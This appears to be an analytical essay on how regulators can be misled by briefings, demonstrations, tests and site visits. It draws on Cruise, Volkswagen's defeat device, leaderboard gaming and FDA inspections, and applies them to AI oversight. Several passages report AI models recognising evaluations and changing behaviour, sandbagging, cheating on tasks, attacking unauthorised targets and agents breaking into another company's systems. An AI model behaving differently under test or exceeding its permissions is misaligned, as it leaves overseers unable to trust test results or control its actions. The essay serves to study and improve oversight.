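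Cruise commissioned and paid for the report, so it was not an independent inquiry. The firm interviewed no regulators, and its account of the meetings rests mainly on employees' memories and company documents. An examination of the engineer's computer could not establish which video the DMV saw. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's, and that the engineering analysis published with it is heavily redacted. He argues that Cruise misled the public and that at some point this became intentional. Cruise's staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after senior communications staff knew that it had moved. The report is still useful, partly because it includes so much that embarrasses Cruise.

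Cruise later admitted more than the law firm Quinn Emanuel had found. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced that the company had accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The charge concerned the written crash report that Cruise filed on the afternoon of 3 October, which left out the dragging although NHTSA required a description of events after the crash. The prosecutors agreed with Quinn Emanuel, however, that employees had tried to show the dragging in the video meeting and that technical problems had prevented it. The admission was part of a deal to defer prosecution, so no court tested the evidence of intent.

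Both readings fit most of what happened in the meetings. A company that expects officials to notice a problem and ask about it will play the video and wait, and so will a company that hopes they miss it. Officials in the room can't tell which kind of company they are dealing with. But they can ask the company to state the important facts aloud and in writing, which would make a later claim of misunderstanding much harder to believe.

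### Briefings by AI companies

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the US House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions. Anews, citing Axios, describes these as among the first briefings the two companies had given lawmakers on the cyber threats posed by their new models. Anthropic was withholding its Mythos Preview model from the public because it feared people could do damage by using it to exploit security flaws, and OpenAI was releasing its GPT-5.4-Cyber model in tiers. The discussions also touched on a White House memo alleging that China was copying American models on an industrial scale. A committee aide called the sessions "proactive engagement".

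Cruise had described its own briefings in much the same way. A company that volunteers a briefing may well be cooperative, but it also chooses the subject. In this case the companies discussed the dangers of their own products alongside a foreign threat to those products, on which their interests and the committee's aligned. Holding the sessions in secret may have been justified, but it meant fewer people might notice an omission.

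By July, developers were briefing officials while the government was still writing its rules. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to brief the administration and lawmakers on the company's next models the following week. Officials expected to finish a framework for safety reviews within weeks. OpenAI's head of public affairs said the meetings would partly cover the new models, including their effects on work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was in Washington that week to lobby for an independent body to vet models. The administration was considering a similar proposal, which would give companies more certainty about reviews. In such meetings, officials hear about a product and how to regulate it from people with a large stake in both.

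Neither news report describes what the companies demonstrated or whether officials received any test records, so there is no basis for accusing the companies of leaving something out. The lesson of the Cruise case still applies, and officials judging AI are worse off in one way. Cruise's regulators could compare its account with what the fire crew had seen and with each other's recollections, whereas staff hearing about an unreleased model may have no outside account of its failures. But the AI companies were not briefing officials about an accident they might be blamed for, so they had less obvious reason to avoid any particular fact.

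### Alarm and reassurance

Demonstrations can also make officials more worried. In the same week as the classified sessions, members of the Homeland Security Committee attended a briefing that demonstrated how jailbroken models, which are AI systems manipulated into ignoring their safeguards, could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called what he had seen after a short period of typing in questions "very scary" and said that "guardrails need to be attached". He wanted Congress and the executive branch to work with industry on them. Anews does not name the organiser or the models, or report how many questions failed to produce a dangerous answer.

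An alarming demonstration can be stronger evidence than a reassuring one. If a model gives usable instructions for an attack even once, it is capable of doing so, whereas one refusal is weak evidence that it will refuse next time. But the organisers of an alarming demonstration also choose what to show. A single frightening answer may justify an investigation, but to decide how strict a rule should be, legislators would still need to know how often the method works, whether it works on the models people use, and how much the answer adds to what a determined person could find elsewhere.

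The Cruise meetings suggest that vivid images can also make it harder to understand what happened. Several interviewees recalled that some DMV officials had not watched the whole video, in some cases because they were so shocked by the pedestrian's injuries that they had their heads in their hands. The images may have kept them from seeing what the car did next. The brief but powerful view of the crash may also have misled the NHTSA officials who praised the video into thinking they had seen everything.

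These episodes can't show how much of an official's reaction is due to vividness, because no comparable group received the same facts in writing. Pfluger's reaction shows only that a demonstration can be followed by a call for rules, which he may already have favoured. An experiment could measure the effect of vividness by randomly giving some officials a live demonstration of a model that fails one time in 50, and others a page stating that failure rate. The researchers would then ask both groups to estimate the rate and choose a policy. Running the experiment once with a striking failure and once with a smooth success would show whether demonstrations distort judgement equally in both directions.

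### Keeping what demonstrations teach

Defenders can reply that demonstrations show officials things no document would. The Cruise case partly supports this. The company's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the agency discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested. When the video played properly for San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, they saw the car move again, asked for replays and questioned Cruise about it. Two of the Cruise employees present had never seen the full video, and one described the moment as a "jolt of lightning". The city's officials may have had an advantage because firefighters had freed the woman from under the car, but the footage could clearly inform people who were able to see it.

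Officials can keep this benefit by taking some choices away from the developer. They could bring their own tasks to an AI demonstration, reveal them only on the day and try several wordings of each. This prevents the developer from rehearsing the exact questions. Officials without technical staff may choose easy tasks, so they would do well to borrow some from a government testing institute. The drawback is that some failures will be trivial, such as when a model misreads an ambiguous instruction, so the developer should have a chance to explain.

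Regulators should also ask the developer to show its worst known failures and explain them. In any briefing, it is useful to ask what the company considers the most serious problem that nobody has yet mentioned. Cruise's lawyers and engineers could have answered that question on the morning of 3 October, but they were waiting for a more specific one. It also helps if the people who found the problem attend. Cruise sent different employees to different meetings, and its chief legal officer told Quinn Emanuel that he went into the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging.

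Full records are the most important material for officials to have, and they should get them before the meeting so that a bad connection or a hurried narrator matters less. The DMV's request for footage is a good example because it named the cameras and the start and end points. An equivalent request for an AI model would specify the version and settings, and cover every run of the demonstration task, including rehearsals and abandoned attempts. These records may be too long to read in full and may contain dangerous instructions, so the agency would need secure storage and staff who can choose which runs to check.

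Companies may be less willing to offer briefings on these terms, and a legislative committee that depends on their goodwill might have to accept weaker terms. But public bodies can still compare what they learned afterwards without anyone's permission, which is how the DMV found out about the dragging.

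## When the system shown is not the system in use

An official who has the full record of a test can still be misled if the product behaves differently once people are using it. The company may have submitted a special version for testing, or built the product to detect when it is being tested. An AI model may have learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it to.

### A special version for the leaderboard

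In April 2025 Meta released two models from its Llama 4 family for anyone to download. It advertised the larger one, Maverick, with a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. That score earned second place, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. When the leaderboard's operators added the released version, it ranked 32nd.

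Meta had partly disclosed the difference by mentioning the experimental version in its announcement. The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. They published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests for people to inspect and revised their policies to stress fair and reproducible results.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. The operators let a few companies test variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error, so a company could gain several places by submitting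 the same model twice and keeping the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The likely gain from testing many variants is less certain. Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the study.

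Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like rather than safety, but a safety test would have the same weakness if a regulator identified the model only by name. The name "Maverick", for example, referred to two systems that behaved quite differently.

### A car that recognised the laboratory

Volkswagen sold the same cars that it submitted for testing, but their software detected when they were in a laboratory. American regulators approved new cars by running them on rollers to a published schedule of speeds. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen in September 2015, the software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If these matched the official test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. Otherwise it switched to a setting that weakened them,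 and its emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease, rose to between 10 and 40 times the legal limit. Software or equipment that does this is called a defeat device.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned the tests. The researchers fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on city streets, motorways and hills in California, and took one as far as Seattle. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met it on the road too,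 so the excess was hard to blame on road driving or diesel engines in general.

The measurements showed a problem but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's Air Resources Board then tested some of the updated cars and found they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device only in September 2015, more than a year after the university's report, when regulators would not approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation.

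AI regulators would find a similar check harder to carry out. The university needed only a few cars, a meter and a public road, and it was looking for one pollutant with a legal limit. There is no single measure of an AI model's safety, and the best record of how a model behaves in use is usually in its developer's logs.

### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that detected the test, but an AI model can pick up a similar ability in training. This ability, called evaluation awareness, may change how the model behaves when it is tested. Tests often contain clues, such as invented data, tools that give inconsistent answers, or an obstacle that seems designed to provoke bad behaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that each generation of models gets better at spotting these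 clues, so a newer model may recognise a test that an older one did not.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use by showing them records of both and asking which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families studied, the newest model scored highest. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or change its behaviour when it does.

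Researchers therefore also count how often a model mentions being tested in the reasoning it writes before answering. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that this rate rose from about 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Later figures are higher, including those for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report the company published with the model.

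| Model | Situation | How often its reasoning mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's deception tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, at the same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, at maximum effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulation built from real coding tasks | 9.6% |
| Several OpenAI models | The original coding tasks | 0.76% |
| Six OpenAI models | A test of whether they respect warnings | 57.0% to 83.7% |
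| The same six models | Roughly comparable real use | 4.6% to 23.5% |

The last two rows come from an OpenAI study that Infobae describes. Researchers used different methods for different rows, so the safest comparisons are within a single study. The counts also exclude any awareness that a model doesn't put into words. Anthropic said its Claude Mythos 5 sometimes had such unspoken awareness.

Models differ in what they do with this awareness. OpenAI and Apollo found evidence that it made models less likely to act covertly, so their tests may have made the models look better than they were. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added a line to a task telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark. The share of attempts in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated then fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only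 fell from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

OpenAI's study of six models found the opposite. Every model respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. The results seemed to depend on how the model's reasoning interpreted the test's purpose. The model succeeded 61.3% of the time when its reasoning correctly identified a test of respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it interpreted the task as resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The real cases only roughly matched the test, but the study is a good reason not to assume that models aware of being tested always behave better.

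Bad behaviour in a test can be just as hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where it could attack outside software projects that were not part of its task. Astra attacked them in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. The institute noted that if Astra attacked only when it correctly believed this, the results would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets. But it also noted that other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before taking unauthorised actions in real security incidents.

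### What a clean record cannot show

In the laboratory, a Volkswagen with a defeat device could produce the same results as a clean car. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test creates the same problem. In the earlier worked example, a regulator started out 50% confident that a model was safe, and ten passes on the regulator's own tasks raised this to 99%. Suppose the regulator still starts out 50% confident that the model is safe, but now divides the other 50% into a 40% chance that it is unsafe in the ordinary way and a 10% chance that it is unsafe but recognises every test and passes as often as a safe model would.

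Ten passes now raise the regulator's confidence that the model is safe to only 83%, and further passes add almost nothing. The passes nearly rule out an ordinary unsafe model, but they can't distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well only in tests. The regulator therefore still thinks a safe model is five times as likely as a test-aware one, as at the start. The probability of a test-aware model has risen from 10% to 17% because an ordinary unsafe model is now very unlikely.

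Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, conclude that behavioural testing cannot establish that a model is free of hidden objectives or deception, because the model may conceal them during the test. After three days of testing Astra, Apollo said that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the model so often mentioned being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

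Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are still often adequate for narrow claims about observable behaviour, such as whether a model treats two groups differently or withstands a specified kind of disruption. Tests can also show that a model has a capability, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the model may be deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

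The problem is also less severe if the model fails to recognise some tests. If the test-aware model in the example recognised only half the tests, and behaved like an ordinary unsafe model in the others, ten passes would raise the regulator's confidence to about 97%. Making tests more realistic is therefore useful, even if some models still recognise them.

Critics of Seth and Sankarapu might object that regulators of aircraft and medical devices also rely on tests, combined with a structured argument for why the product is safe. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand better how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which they operate. They propose examining a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, for example with probes, which are simple detectors that researchers train on the model's internal activity. In one study they cite,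 probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. A stronger objection is that this required access that outside testers usually lack, and that a developer could train a model to pass the probe. Seth and Sankarapu themselves say such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

### What a regulator should ask to have fixed

Before relying on a test, a regulator needs to know exactly what the developer tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, is a useful starting point because a developer wrote it. OpenAI recommends that outside evaluators' reports disclose, subject to security and confidentiality:

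- the claim that the test is meant to support, and enough about the tasks to show what they measure
- the model and its reasoning setting, tools and safeguards, and the "harness", which is the software that lets it use tools, keep track of its work and retry
- the budget, including time, computing cost and number of attempts
- how the evaluators tried to draw out the model's best performance or worst behaviour
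- how they checked for cheating, refusals, evaluation awareness, sandbagging and answers that the model already knew, and how these affected the score.

These details can change a result considerably. OpenAI describes how METR, an independent testing organisation, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers removed successes that the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but it showed signs of recognising a safety test in 52% of samples, compared with none in a control version. A regulator who saw only the scores would not know about these signs, which are a reason to interpret the scores with caution.

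Test results also depend on the safeguards in place. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with and without instructions on when to ask the user for approval. With these instructions, the rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. A regulator should therefore ask for results with the safeguards that users will have, to see how the product behaves as sold, and without them, to see what could happen if someone removes or gets round them.

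OpenAI's list does not settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developer's or user's intentions), where evaluation awareness causes the most trouble. It also asks evaluators to describe the system they tested, but does not ask the developer to show that it releases the same system. Apollo, for example, tested a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. That may have been close enough, but a regulator should ask for a unique identifier for the tested version and a list of every later change, including changes to its standing instructions and filters. Cryptographic methods could eventually prove which version an evaluator tested, so the regulator would not have to rely on the developer's word.

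Even if the system shown exactly matches the one released, the match may not last. Within four weeks of releasing Astra, OpenAI launched a line of always-on agents that run on it and corrected some of the published health results because it had set up the tests wrongly. A regulator could require new tests whenever a developer changes the model itself, gives it more powerful tools or weakens a safeguard. Repeating every test after each small update would be too expensive, but a short set of new tasks could show whether a fuller review is needed.

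Some of this retesting should be unannounced. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers it might test their vehicles in any conditions drivers could reasonably be expected to meet. An AI regulator could similarly test through ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer couldn't prepare a special version for it. The model might still detect that the tasks are tests, so the regulator would also need to compare the results with a sample of real use that it selects from the developer's logs, with personal details removed.

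## Site visits

On a site visit, regulators may meet people who never give briefings and notice things that nobody planned to show them. How much they learn depends on arrangements that the host often controls, such as the date.

### What a host can prepare

| Part of the visit | What the host can change beforehand | What it can't easily change |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | It can clean up, write missing procedures or pause risky work | Equipment that takes months to replace, and records that outsiders already hold |
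| Route | It can choose the rooms, or furnish one for the occasion | Rooms off the route, if visitors may ask to see them |
| Escort | It can pick someone persuasive, or someone who doesn't know about the problems | What visitors see or measure for themselves |
| Interviews | It can choose and coach staff, and put a manager in the room | What staff say in private to visitors who chose them |
| Records | It can select, tidy or backdate documents | Time-stamped computer logs, unless it can alter those too |
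| Length of stay | It can fill the timetable with talks | What visitors find if they are free to stay longer |

A notorious example of a prepared route is US Vice President Joe Biden's tour of the blood-testing company Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California, in July 2015. The journalist John Carreyrou reported in *Bad Blood* (2018) that staff cleared and repainted a room, lined it with shelves of Theranos's own devices, and showed it to Biden in place of the real laboratory, which used commercial analysers. Biden called the room "the laboratory of the future". Federal inspectors, who had the power to examine the laboratory's records, completed an inspection there that November and concluded that the laboratory's practices put patients in immediate jeopardy.

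Inspectors can also lose the advantage of surprise after they arrive. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal regulator, concluded in its 2011 report that the operator, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, had regularly given unauthorised warning of inspections, which US law forbids. Guards at the gate announced inspectors by radio, and staff on the surface phoned the crews underground. While inspectors travelled to a distant part of the mine, crews had time to improve the ventilation or spread crushed limestone over explosive coal dust. A jury later convicted the mine's head of security of lying to investigators about the warnings and obstructing their inquiry.

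An escort has even more influence when visitors can't understand what the workers are saying. *COVID-19 Complicates Already Challenged FDA Foreign Inspection Program* (Denigan-Macauley, 2020) describes interviews with 18 FDA investigators who inspect foreign drug plants. Denigan-Macauley is a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The FDA generally relied on translators provided by the plants, and 11 of the 18 investigators said this could leave them unsure whether the translation was accurate. One said that translators hired by a plant were sometimes consultants who seemed to be coaching its staff during the inspection.

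The length of a visit matters most when the host knows when it will end. US investigators fitted foreign inspections back to back into three-week trips that could cover three countries, so an extra day at one plant meant less time at another. Plant staff who knew this could answer slowly and wait for the investigators to leave. The FDA has also tried one-day visits to sites it chooses by risk. The FDA says it had made about 46 of these visits by late April 2026, and that investigators found nothing that required action at most of them. Investigators stayed longer at some sites after finding significant problems, but this helps only if there are signs of trouble on the first day.

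### Announced and unannounced drug inspections

The FDA almost always inspects American drug plants without warning. In 2018 its US-based investigators generally gave foreign plants about 12 weeks' notice, and they took part in 90% of inspections in India and 73% in China. FDA staff based in those countries gave five days or less, and in India sometimes only 30 minutes. Fourteen of the 18 investigators saw drawbacks in giving notice, chiefly that plants could fix problems before anyone arrived, and 12 generally preferred surprise visits. One of them said the FDA had no data to test that preference.

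GAO's *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022) reports that the FDA cut notice of inspections in India to one business day or less between January 2014 and August 2015. Chemjobber (2019) quotes the journalist Katherine Eban's account of one of the first visits, when two inspectors feared that a plant had heard they were coming on Monday and went on Sunday instead. Eban writes that they expected the quality control laboratory to be quiet but found it full of workers backdating documents.

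The FDA decided not to extend the scheme, partly because it had no proper protocol or criteria for judging the results. It began recording whether each inspection was announced only in June 2020, and a month later the pandemic led it to give notice of them all. A new trial of surprise visits had begun in India by April 2022. The agency was still evaluating interim results in January 2025, according to Pharma Manufacturing, but that May it said it would expand surprise visits abroad. It conducted 87% of its Indian inspections without warning in fiscal 2026, up from 47% a year earlier, according to News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers*.

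The published violation rates do not show how much difference advance notice made. When the FDA announced the expansion, it said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign plants had time to prepare. But DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA & Foreign Mfg Inspections* says the GAO's 2022 report found similar levels of deficiencies in foreign and domestic plants. EIN Presswire's *FDA Foreign Inspection Gap Grows as U.S. Drug Imports Surge*, a press release for a study led by the head of a regulatory data company, gives rates of 61.9% abroad and 49.3% in the US for violations of any severity. The press release suggests that surprise visits would reveal even more violations abroad. They may well, but comparing foreign plants with American ones can't show this, because the plants differ in much more than the notice they receive.

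Comparing announced and unannounced visits within one country has a similar problem. In 2018 the FDA's China office gave five days' notice of routine inspections but none when following up a specific concern. If 40% of the plants under suspicion had serious violations, compared with 10% of the others, unannounced visits would find serious violations four times as often even if notice made no difference.

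The bias can also run the other way. Rediff's *Indian pharma companies see sharp drop in adverse USFDA findings in 2025* (2026) gives the results of inspections in India for two years in which the FDA was moving towards surprise visits:

| Indian drug plants | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections with known results | 284 | 212 |
| Serious violations | 20 (7.0%) | 11 (5.2%) |
| Violations of any severity | 126 (44%) | 103 (49%) |

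Serious violations became less common and violations overall became more common, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance. An analyst told Rediff that the FDA had already filtered out weaker plants and moved on to more complex products. The threat of surprise visits may also make plants comply better all year, in which case inspectors would find fewer violations because the policy was working.

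To measure the effect of advance notice, the FDA would need to choose at random which of a group of similar plants to notify in advance. It would also need to account for differences between inspectors, which may explain some of the "tremendous variation in inspection outcomes" in its foreign programme that members of Congress complained about in 2024.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

Research on air pollution provides better evidence about the effect of advance notice. Under the US Clean Air Act, some official monitors take readings only one day in six, on a schedule that polluters and local governments can know in advance. Using satellite data, Zou (2021) found in *Unwatched Pollution* that the air in monitored areas was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off than on days when they were on.

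The selection problem is much smaller here because Zou compared each place with itself. Weekly patterns are also unlikely to explain the gap, since a six-day monitoring cycle falls on each day of the week in turn. Zou attributes the gap to people briefly cutting pollution on monitored days, especially when high pollution put a city at greater risk of breaking the rules. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests local governments helped coordinate the cuts. According to the American Economic Association, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have more wood product manufacturing and mining, though a county-level correlation doesn't show which firms were responsible.

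Whoever runs an air-quality monitor can choose when to switch it off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou examined more than 1,300 US monitors to see whether they were off more often when the local government had forecast bad air. One in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on those days, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with similar patterns.

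An AI company that knew the date of an inspection would have a similar incentive if caution slowed its work. It could postpone a risky experiment, or restrict its AI agents for a week and then relax the rules. Nobody has measured how often this happens. But the company's logs might serve the same purpose as Zou's satellite, since they can cover the days when no inspector was there. Regulators would need to obtain logs for a period they chose and have some way of knowing that the logs were complete.

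### What there is to see at an AI company

Some dangers in a factory are easy to see. Denigan-Macauley describes an FDA investigator at an Indian drug plant who saw a live moth floating in raw material. Staff kept using the material after the investigator pointed out the moth.

An AI company's office has desks, screens and meeting rooms like any other software firm's. Visitors to a data centre see rows of servers, cooling equipment, power supplies and locked doors. The model is a very large set of numbers stored on some of those servers, and the servers look the same whether the model refuses to help with a cyberattack or gives full instructions. The data centre may also belong to another company, whose staff know little about what customers run there.

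Officials can still learn useful things from a tour. They can check how hard it would be for an intruder to reach the servers, and pick an engineer at random to try to open files the company says are restricted. They can find out who has the authority to shut a model down and watch them practise doing it. The size of the power supply also gives a rough upper limit on a site's computing capacity, which matters where a law covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

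Officials can learn little about how a model will behave from what they see on a site visit. Meeting an impressive safety team does not help them predict this either, because a careless developer can employ thoughtful people and ignore them. Officials are therefore about as likely to find a tidy office and a persuasive safety team at a careless developer as at a careful one.

Outsiders investigating why a model misbehaved need access that a guided tour doesn't give them. According to The Decoder, the testing organisation METR says they should be able to run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They could do some of this on the company's premises.

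### Six days at OpenAI

One of the best-documented visits to an AI company took place after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI to investigate the agents' behaviour. They were not regulators, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

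OpenAI first gave the visitors two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It invited them back for two days in early August, when they asked how it had put together the data, and for another two in mid-August, when it gave them a fuller set of records because their second report had noted gaps. The extra time also let them correct mistakes. For example, they learned only on the third visit that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of one of the agents.

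OpenAI gave the investigators over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, far more than they could read. To finish the transcripts alone during their six days on site, each investigator would have had to read about 72 a day. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the output of these analysis agents was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators also said that their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

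OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's internal investigation and planned fixes. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume its work would especially have needed to know about the fixes.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the visit. It allowed the investigators to quote only 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning, though their private report had included more than 100. The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credit to run OpenAI's models.

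Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected their judgement when they drafted the report and negotiated what to remove, but they stand by their main conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data when asked. The investigation may still have been useful, but OpenAI could have ended it after two days.

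Other assessors face some of the same restrictions. OpenAI later agreed to let Apollo Research work inside the company for four months. But Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo may speak to. A longer stay gives assessors more time to spot what is missing, but it can't make up for not meeting the staff who know about it.

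### When to give notice

Regulators have good reasons for announcing some visits. FDA officials told the GAO that notice helps the agency avoid wasted trips, get help with travel and keep its investigators safe. FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022) mentions that transport is unreliable in remote areas and that inspectors need an escort in some economic zones. Three of the 18 investigators Denigan-Macauley described saw benefits to giving notice in some cases, such as before the approval of a new drug, when the plant needs time to assemble the right documents and staff.

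The objections about cost and safety are weaker now that the FDA makes most of its visits to Indian plants without warning. After its first Indian scheme, it stopped involving plants in visa and hotel arrangements, which also removed one way for them to learn the date of a visit. Travel should be less of an obstacle for AI regulators, at least where a developer's main offices are in their country.

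Making sure the right staff are present is a more serious problem at an AI company. Only a few people may understand a particular training run, and they could all be working elsewhere when inspectors arrive unannounced. Advance notice would help, but the company doesn't need to choose the date or know what inspectors will ask. The FDA announces domestic inspections only in specific programmes and cases, so that the appropriate records and staff are available, and it does not let companies negotiate the day or time.

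An AI regulator could give a week's notice so that the company can clear the inspectors through security and make sure key staff are there. At the same time, it could order the company to preserve all its logs, and wait until the day of the visit to say which records and people it wants to see. Some FDA investigators said they could still find serious deficiencies on announced visits by checking computer records that show when someone created, changed or deleted a file.

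Unannounced visits are more important for checking things a company can change in an afternoon, such as who has access to a model or what its agents may do without permission. But a regulator needs a legal right of entry to make them. The FDA can act against a firm that delays or refuses an unannounced inspection, whereas a testing institute that relies on invitations has to visit on a day that suits the developer.

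## Hospitality, familiarity and status

Officials who visit a company or attend its briefings often receive benefits as well as information, such as dinner, paid travel, early access to a product or an introduction to the company's famous founder. Such interested hospitality differs from a bribe because nobody agrees to do anything in return. It can still influence honest officials, including those who are sure that it changes nothing. They may feel that they owe a favour, come to like people they see often, defer to people with higher status or more expertise, or hope to work for the company one day.

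### The well-treated visitor

In *Political Pilgrims* (1981), the sociologist Paul Hollander studied Western intellectuals who toured the Soviet Union, China and Cuba and came home full of praise. Their hosts treated them as important people, with comfortable hotels, banquets and meetings with senior leaders, and decided what they would see. Hollander called these practices "techniques of hospitality".

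A guest who goes from a model farm to a school to a banquet has little time to wander off, and may be too tired to think about what the tour left out. Flattery makes it awkward to ask a rude question. It also gives guests a reason to think well of their hosts, since they may take the hosts' admiration as a sign of good judgement.

Hollander thought that the visitors' hopes mattered more than the hospitality. Many were disillusioned with their own societies and arrived wanting to admire another. He had no comparison group of similar visitors who paid their own way, so his book can't show how much the hospitality added. Officials visiting an AI company are less likely to be looking for a better society, and they can check what they heard when they get home, though tiredness and good manners affect them too.

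### A small gift in the laboratory

A free dinner usually comes with a sales talk, and perhaps the prospect of another dinner, so it is hard to tell which of these changed a guest's mind. Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) ran a series of laboratory experiments in Munich to isolate the effect of the gift, reported in *You Owe Me*. The published article drew on 740 students, according to a summary by Romagnoli (2017), also called *You owe me*. The figures below come from Malmendier and Schmidt's 2012 working paper, which had 356 participants.

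In each of 20 rounds, one student, the chooser, was paid a fixed wage of 20 tokens to choose between two products for another student, the client. The products were simple lotteries, so it was easy to see which was better. One of the two sellers could send the chooser a gift of two tokens, but had to decide before seeing the products, so the gift gave no information about their quality. The students were anonymous and changed partners every round. Neither the sellers nor the client learned which product the chooser had picked, so the chooser could not expect a reward from them for the choice.

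| The giver's product, compared with its rival | Chosen when gifts were impossible | Chosen after a gift | Chosen when the seller kept the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 2 points more on average | 91.7% | 92.8% | 55.6% |
| Worth the same on average | 41.7% | 85.3% | 26.2% |
| Worth 2 points less | Under 10% | 47.1% | Almost never |
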